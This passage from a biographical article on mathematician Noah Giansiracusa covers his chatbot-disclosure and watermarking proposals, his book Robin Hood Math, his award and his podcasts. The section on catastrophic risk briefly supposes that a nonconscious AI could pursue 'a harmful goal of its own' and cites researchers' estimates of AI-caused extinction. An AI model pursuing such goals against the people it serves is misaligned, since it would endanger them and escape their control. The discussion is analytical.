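A month later, Giansiracusa made specific proposals in the Scientific American article *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*. Technology executives were asking for regulation without saying what it should contain, and ChatGPT's many uses had disrupted European plans to regulate AI one purpose at a time. He wanted rules specifically for chatbots, based on how companies make them. A chatbot first learns from a vast body of text, and human evaluators then score its answers for qualities such as accuracy. He would require companies to publish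 both that text and the evaluators' instructions. He compared these disclosures to the list of ingredients on food, and noted that Mary Shelley had let readers glimpse the mind of Frankenstein's monster by listing the books it read.

His third rule was compulsory watermarking, which slightly alters how often a chatbot uses certain words. For example, software could use a secret rule to sort the possible next words into two equal groups and nudge the chatbot towards the first. About 500 of every 1,000 words in ordinary text would come from that group, and chance would rarely move the count by much more than 30. A count of 600 would be strong evidence that the chatbot wrote the text. In a message of 20 words, the same nudge would raise the count only from about 10 to 12, which is too small a difference to be evidence. Companies would register their watermarks with a federal agency, and anyone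 could paste in a passage to see which chatbot had probably written it.

This would have helped teachers, since he considered OpenAI's own tool for detecting ChatGPT's output "terribly unreliable". But a watermark gets weaker as someone rewrites the text, and a register covers only the companies that join it and identifies who wrote a passage, not whether it is true. Giansiracusa said the three rules would not slow AI progress, which seems right for the watermark. He did not discuss what companies might lose by showing competitors their training text.

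The Berkman Klein Center's *There's a Simple Reason Why I'm Sure A.I. Won't Achieve Consciousness* (2026) summarises a May 2026 Slate article in which he likened chatbots to flip-books, whose still pictures give an illusion of movement. He argued that chatbots reduce to formulas and that their appearance of having a mind is a similar illusion. The analogy is a good warning against trusting appearances, but it would settle the question only if formulas could not also describe a conscious brain, and many philosophers and scientists think they could.

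His recent articles also cover subjects outside platforms and chatbots, as a list kept by the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard centre for the study of the internet and society, shows. The main dated ones are these:

| Date | Outlet | Title or subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wired | Facebook's hate speech figures | The share of removals that software finds first does not show how much stays up |
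| Early 2022 | Boston Globe | Control of the news feed | Facebook should let users adjust its algorithm |
| February 2023 | TIME | *Big Tech Hasn't Fixed AI's Misinformation Problem—Yet* | Trustworthiness may help decide which AI company succeeds |
| March 2023 | Scientific American | *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer* | Chatbot makers should disclose how they train their products and watermark the output |
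| August 2025 | TIME | *How the Secret Algorithms Behind Social Media Actually Work* (book excerpt) | Clicking on poor content brings more of it |
| December 2025 | Boston Globe | *Algorithmic pricing is scary. It doesn't have to be.* | Legislators should first identify which features of it they dislike |
| January 2026 | Slate | *Why Does Greenland Look So Big on the Map?* | The familiar map misleads people about the island's size |
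| May 2026 | Slate | *There's a Simple Reason Why I'm Sure A.I. Won't Achieve Consciousness* | Chatbots resemble flip-books |

### Deepfakes on air

Broadcasters have mostly interviewed him about fake news and AI. Bentley University lists interviews with BBC Radio 4's *The Media Show*, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and a Gallup podcast, as well as a two-part Korean documentary on fake news from November 2023. In a Slate podcast, he discussed why a fake video of President Zelensky had failed. He has appeared twice on *Carl Higbie's Frontline* on the conservative channel Newsmax, once to discuss whether AI needs regulation.

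Giansiracusa appeared on CNN with the presenter Kim Brunhuber three times in connection with the 2024 US election. They discussed the fake telephone message from Joe Biden, the technology companies' pledge on deepfakes, and election officials' complaints about the chatbot on Elon Musk's X. These cases call for different remedies, because prosecutors can charge a person who fakes a politician's voice, but there may be no forger to charge when a chatbot gives a voter a wrong answer. His speakers' bureau also lists a Ms. Magazine article, *How AI Puts Elections at Risk—And the Needed Safeguards*.

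### The risk of catastrophe

Giansiracusa has written little about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. His clearest signed remark is in the March 2023 article for Scientific American, where he mentioned a "slim but nonzero chance of catastrophic disaster" that some people fear. He listed it with autonomous weapons, facial recognition, self-driving cars and job losses as subjects that he thought would bog down a law on chatbots. He gave no probability, and a catastrophic disaster need not mean extinction.

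A small risk can still deserve priority if the potential loss is large enough. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Giansiracusa's case for dealing with chatbots first holds despite this objection because it is based on speed. Legislators could have passed a narrow rule in 2023 while they argued about the rest. But his case doesn't justify delaying the rest for long.

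Some prominent researchers would also dispute the word "slim". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10%. In *AI教父辛顿反驳黄仁勋*, Zhang (2026) reported in Chinese that Hinton defended this estimate against Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, in November 2026. Hinton said that researchers who believe AI threatens humanity would be irresponsible to keep quiet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that people had given such warnings for years and asked why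 this one had spread so widely.

Nobody can calculate these odds from past cases, so Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are judgements. The popularity of a warning does not make it more or less likely to be true. But both men know the technology well, and anyone who considers the chance slim needs an argument against their estimates. Giansiracusa's article contains none, because he wrote it more than three years earlier, on a different subject and about much weaker systems.

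Harvard and Bentley list no later article by him on extinction. In a 2026 interview with Higher Education Digest, he said he expected "plenty more good and bad coming from AI" and described Gaurav Shah, his co-host on the podcast *AI in Academia*, as more optimistic about technology than he is. His certainty that chatbots are not conscious doesn't imply that they are safe, because a nonconscious system could still help someone build a weapon or pursue a harmful goal of its own.

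## Robin Hood Math, the 2026 award and present work

Giansiracusa's second book is about what readers can do for themselves, whereas in most of his articles he wanted companies or legislators to make changes. He told Higher Education Digest that he was tired of reading critiques of big technology companies that offered no concrete way to resist their algorithms. Riverhead published the book in the United States as *Robin Hood Math* on 5 August 2025, and Torva published it in Britain as *Robin Hood Maths*. The name comes from his aim of taking mathematical power from the rich and sharing it with everyone else.

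Giansiracusa (2025) opens *Robin Hood Maths* with an ordinary day on which companies and institutions keep turning a person into numbers, a process he calls "numerification". His familiar examples include follower counts and credit scores. Among the stranger ones, an investment firm in Connecticut scores each employee on 77 measures, and a hospice chaplain in Minneapolis earns one "productivity point" for visiting a dying patient and one and three-quarters for taking part in a funeral. Giansiracusa then repeats the day, this time with the reader using the tools taught in later chapters.

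### Weighted sums and college rankings

The chapter on rankings teaches the weighted sum, which combines several scores into one. Facebook's formula for ranking posts has the same form, with probabilities in place of scores.

In an invented example, College A scores 90 for reputation and 60 for graduation, while College B scores 70 and 75. If reputation counts for 20% and graduation for 80%, A gets 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 and B gets 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 75 = 74, so B leads. If reputation counts for 60% and graduation for 40%, A leads by 78 to 72 with the same scores. The lead switches when the weight on reputation passes three-sevenths, or about 43%, so whoever sets the weights decides which college ranks first.

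*Let's Reclaim Rankings*, an article adapted from the chapter, examines the Best Colleges list of the magazine U.S. News & World Report. To put class sizes, salaries and graduation rates on one scale, the magazine converts each figure to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a college is above or below average. US graduation rates average around 55%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so a college that graduates 89.5% of its students gets (89.5 − 55) / 23 = 1.5, and one that graduates 32% gets −1. The magazine then takes a weighted sum of the Z-scores.

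The largest weight, 20%, goes to a survey of what administrators at other colleges think, which Giansiracusa calls a popularity contest. Faculty salaries count for 6%, more than the share of first-year students who return (5%) or the number of students per teacher (3%).

In September 2023 the magazine made the biggest change to its method in forty years. Brandeis University fell from 44th to 60th, the University of Chicago fell from 6th to 12th, and Fresno State rose 64 places, although the colleges' data had changed very little. Giansiracusa thinks the most important change was cutting the weight on small classes from 8% to zero. This hurt Brandeis, which keeps its classes small on an endowment of about $1 billion, compared with Harvard's $53 billion. He approved of some other changes, such as ignoring alumni donations, because they reduced the advantage of wealth.

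He suspects the magazine had another motive. In early 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, accused his own university of giving U.S. News misleading data. Giansiracusa knew Thaddeus from algebraic geometry and had used a result from Thaddeus's thesis, also about adjusting weights, in his own dissertation. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used course directories to estimate the true figure at between 62.7% and 66.9%. Columbia had also reported that all its full-time faculty held the highest degree in their field, but Thaddeus found 66 who apparently did not.

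U.S. News withdrew Columbia's second-place ranking and ranked it 18th the following year. In its 2023 overhaul, the magazine dropped five factors, including class size and faculty degrees. Giansiracusa thinks this looks like damage control, though he admits that correlation isn't causation. The timing fits, but the magazine would also have had a good reason to stop using a figure it had just learned it could not verify.

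His remedy is for readers to make their own rankings. They choose the factors, rank the options on each one, with 1 as the best, and take a weighted sum of the ranks. The lowest total wins. He gives this example for a student who is interested in politics and likes warm weather and basketball:

| Factor | Tufts | UCLA | Georgetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weather | 3 | 1 | 2 |
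| Students per teacher | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Basketball | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, Georgetown wins with 1.5, ahead of UCLA with 2 and Tufts with 2.25. With 35% each on weather and basketball and 15% each on the other factors, UCLA wins with 1.6, ahead of Georgetown with 1.7 and Tufts with 2.55. Giansiracusa concludes that the choice between UCLA and Georgetown depends too much on the weights, but that Tufts is safely third.

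Tufts's position is less certain. With 30% each on the city and the student-teacher ratio and 20% each on weather and basketball, Tufts scores 2.1 and UCLA 2.2, which puts Tufts second. No set of weights puts Tufts ahead of Georgetown, because Georgetown does at least as well on each factor. These results support his advice to try many weights before trusting a ranking. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. Tufts has 10 students per teacher, Georgetown 11 and UCLA 18, so he treats Tufts and Georgetown as tied, and readers have to make similar judgements.

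Readers can use the same method to calculate a personal inflation rate. The US Consumer Price Index weights 80,000 goods and services by what a typical household spends on them. Suppose someone spends half their budget on rent, which rose 6%, 30% on food, which rose 2%, and 20% on transport, which rose 1%. Their inflation rate is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8%. If their employer raises their pay only by an official rate of 3%, they can afford less than before.

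Credit scores give people less control. FICO, the most popular credit score in the US, gives payment history 35% of the weight, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and credit mix 10% each. Giansiracusa infers that avoiding late payments matters more than avoiding credit inquiries. This is sensible advice, but FICO keeps the details of its formula secret, so nobody outside the company can use these percentages to calculate how many points one late payment would take off a score.

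### Chance, risk and the feed

Other chapters cover decisions with uncertain results. One of the book's main concepts is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million has an expected value of $1, so buyers lose $1 on average. If nobody wins and the prize grows to $3 million, the same ticket has an expected value of $3, ignoring the chance of sharing the prize. Giansiracusa describes how professional gamblers have used a formula from probability theory to beat lotteries and casinos.

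He also teaches covariance, which measures how far two uncertain quantities tend to rise and fall together. If X and Y are the returns on two investments, and variance measures how widely each one varies, the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Investments that fall at the same time have a positive covariance, which adds to the total risk. Giansiracusa applies the idea to job hunting, where sending more applications helps only up to a point. Suppose 20 employers each have an independent 5% chance of offering someone an interview. The chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But if there is a 30% chance that the whole industry will stop hiring, no number of applications to it can raise the chance of an interview above 70%. He suggests applying to some professional schools as well. A school with a 50% chance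 of admitting the person, whatever happens to the industry, would halve the risk of ending up with nothing.

According to Kirkus Reviews, *Robin Hood Math* also covers Bayesian formulas, which describe how far evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks the odds that a rumour is true are 1 to 4. If they then see evidence that is four times as likely when the rumour is true as when it is false, the odds become even.

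Social media companies also rank posts by expected value, and they estimate the probabilities from each person's past responses. Giansiracusa therefore told Bentley University that people should scroll past posts that make them angry instead of commenting. Publishers Weekly's article on *Robin Hood Math* (2025) mentions a subtler tip: use Facebook's angry-face reaction, because the algorithm does not count it as a sign of interest. This works only while Facebook keeps the reaction's weight at zero, and the company has changed that weight before.

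His advice on searching and shopping needs hardly any mathematics. Google's Web tab removes AI summaries and sponsored links. Amazon shoppers can sort products by price or customer rating instead of accepting the default "Featured" order. According to one study, shoppers using that default had to scroll down to the 17th item to find the best deal.

### Reviews and the limits of self-defence

The trade press liked the book. Publishers Weekly found it "cogent and breezy" and said it "successfully brings math to the people". Kirkus Reviews said it "reads like a good yarn" and called Giansiracusa a "lively and engaging storyteller". Both reviews are short, and neither discusses how much difference the methods would make against large companies.

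Giansiracusa largely accepts the objection that a reader who understands a company's formula still can't change it. He told Bentley University that only legislation can end this kind of market manipulation, because the largest companies have a captive audience and can set the rules as they like. In *How To Beat the Algorithms That Are Designed To Exploit Us*, he concedes that learning companies' formulas "won't stop them from treating you like a number". In the book, he writes that "math won't solve all your problems" but can help. He therefore offers math as something to use until legislators act.

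This answer works well for people making their own choices, who can rank colleges or spread their investments without a company's permission. But people whom a company scores depend on what that company discloses. Readers know FICO's weights because FICO published them, and they know how feeds work largely because of leaks. Giansiracusa describes hiring software that gives applicants no feedback, so they have to guess which keywords to include. Even a mathematics professor at Columbia had to search archived web pages to check one figure. Numeracy is most useful when the numbers are public, which strengthens the case for the disclosure rules Giansiracusa proposed for chatbots.

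Some of the benefits also leave other people worse off. If every applicant sends out more applications, or every video maker learns what the algorithm rewards, they all do more work for the same number of jobs and views. Giansiracusa argues that when mathematics helps individuals it helps everyone, and gives the example of people who get vaccinated once they understand the risks. His claim holds for vaccination, which also protects others, but not for competition over a fixed number of jobs or views.

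### The award and the Harvard post

The Joint Policy Board for Mathematics (JPBM) chose Giansiracusa for its 2026 Communications Award, Amstat News reported on 1 October 2025 in *Joint Policy Board for Mathematics Communications Award*. The board is made up of four American mathematics and statistics societies. One of them, the Mathematical Association of America, says the award began in 1988, is worth $2,000 and goes to people who bring mathematical ideas to nonmathematical audiences "on a sustained basis".

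The citation praises his "extraordinary contributions to public understanding of the societal impacts of algorithms" through his books and media work, according to *About Noah*, a biography on the website of Breaking Math, a podcast he now co-hosts. Many earlier winners, including Martin Gardner and Roger Penrose, received the award for conveying the beauty or excitement of mathematics. Natalie Dean, who won in 2024 for explaining COVID models and predictions to the public, is a closer precedent.

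Biographies give two titles for his position at Harvard, perhaps because it changed. In July 2025 the Berkman Klein Center's *Robin Hood Math* called him an "RSM Visiting Scholar", referring to its Institute for Rebooting Social Media. Penguin Random House (2025) also called him a visiting scholar when the book came out that August. The Breaking Math biography, from early 2026, calls him a faculty associate. He has held the Harvard affiliation alongside his professorship at Bentley.

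### Two podcasts

Giansiracusa has co-hosted the podcast *AI in Academia* since 2024 with Gaurav Shah, who heads academic technologies at Bentley. Shah had heard him as a guest on another podcast and thought they would make a good pair. In each episode, they talk to a guest about how AI affects teaching, research and university administration (Giansiracusa and Shah, 2024). By mid-2026 they had released 22 episodes.

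He first appeared on Breaking Math as a guest, to discuss *Robin Hood Math*. Breaking Math (2026) introduced him as co-host on 3 February 2026, in the show's ninth-anniversary episode. The other host is Autumn Phaneuf, an expert in industrial engineering and operations research. Their subjects range from chaos theory and black holes to the ethics of AI.

He has also worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the World Trade Organization, congressional offices and banks. He told Higher Education Digest that he would like to spend more time mentoring academics who want to write books and appear in the media but don't know how to start.

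### Forecasts about AI

In the same interview, Giansiracusa made two forecasts about AI. The interview is undated, but it mentions the 2026 award, so it took place after the award was announced in October 2025. It was online by June 2026.

Giansiracusa expects that over the next five to ten years, companies will put advertisements in chatbot conversations and use what people tell chatbots to target them with advertisements elsewhere on the web. He called this trend "nearly undeniable and inescapable". It follows from the view in both his books that advertising income shapes what technology companies build. But the targeting elsewhere is less certain than the advertisements in chatbots, because a company could match an advertisement to the current question without keeping a profile of the user. Privacy laws could also restrict such profiles, and companies that earn enough from subscriptions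 would have less reason to build them.

He also forecasts that AI will affect research much as email did. Email let researchers exchange letters and reviews far faster, but it brought so many messages that they had less time for research. He suspects that AI will speed everything up until people are too busy keeping up to think deeply, though he hopes he is wrong. The comparison is convincing if AI makes papers and proofs quicker to produce than to read, but weaker if AI also does much of the reading and checking, since people still had to read and answer email themselves.

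On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Mathematicians had believed that, for large numbers of points, a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. The model used algebraic number theory to construct better ones.

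Three days later, in Breaking Math's *AI Solves 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* (2026), Giansiracusa and Phaneuf interviewed Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician involved in the project, who thought the result might deserve a place in a top journal. In Breaking Math's accompanying post, *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?*, Phaneuf advised mathematicians to adapt and argued that AI "cannot understand something for you". One reader replied that checking hundreds of believable dead ends could use up mathematicians' time, which resembles Giansiracusa's worry about research. He does not appear to have published his own view on this result or on the AI-produced proofs that followed in the autumn.
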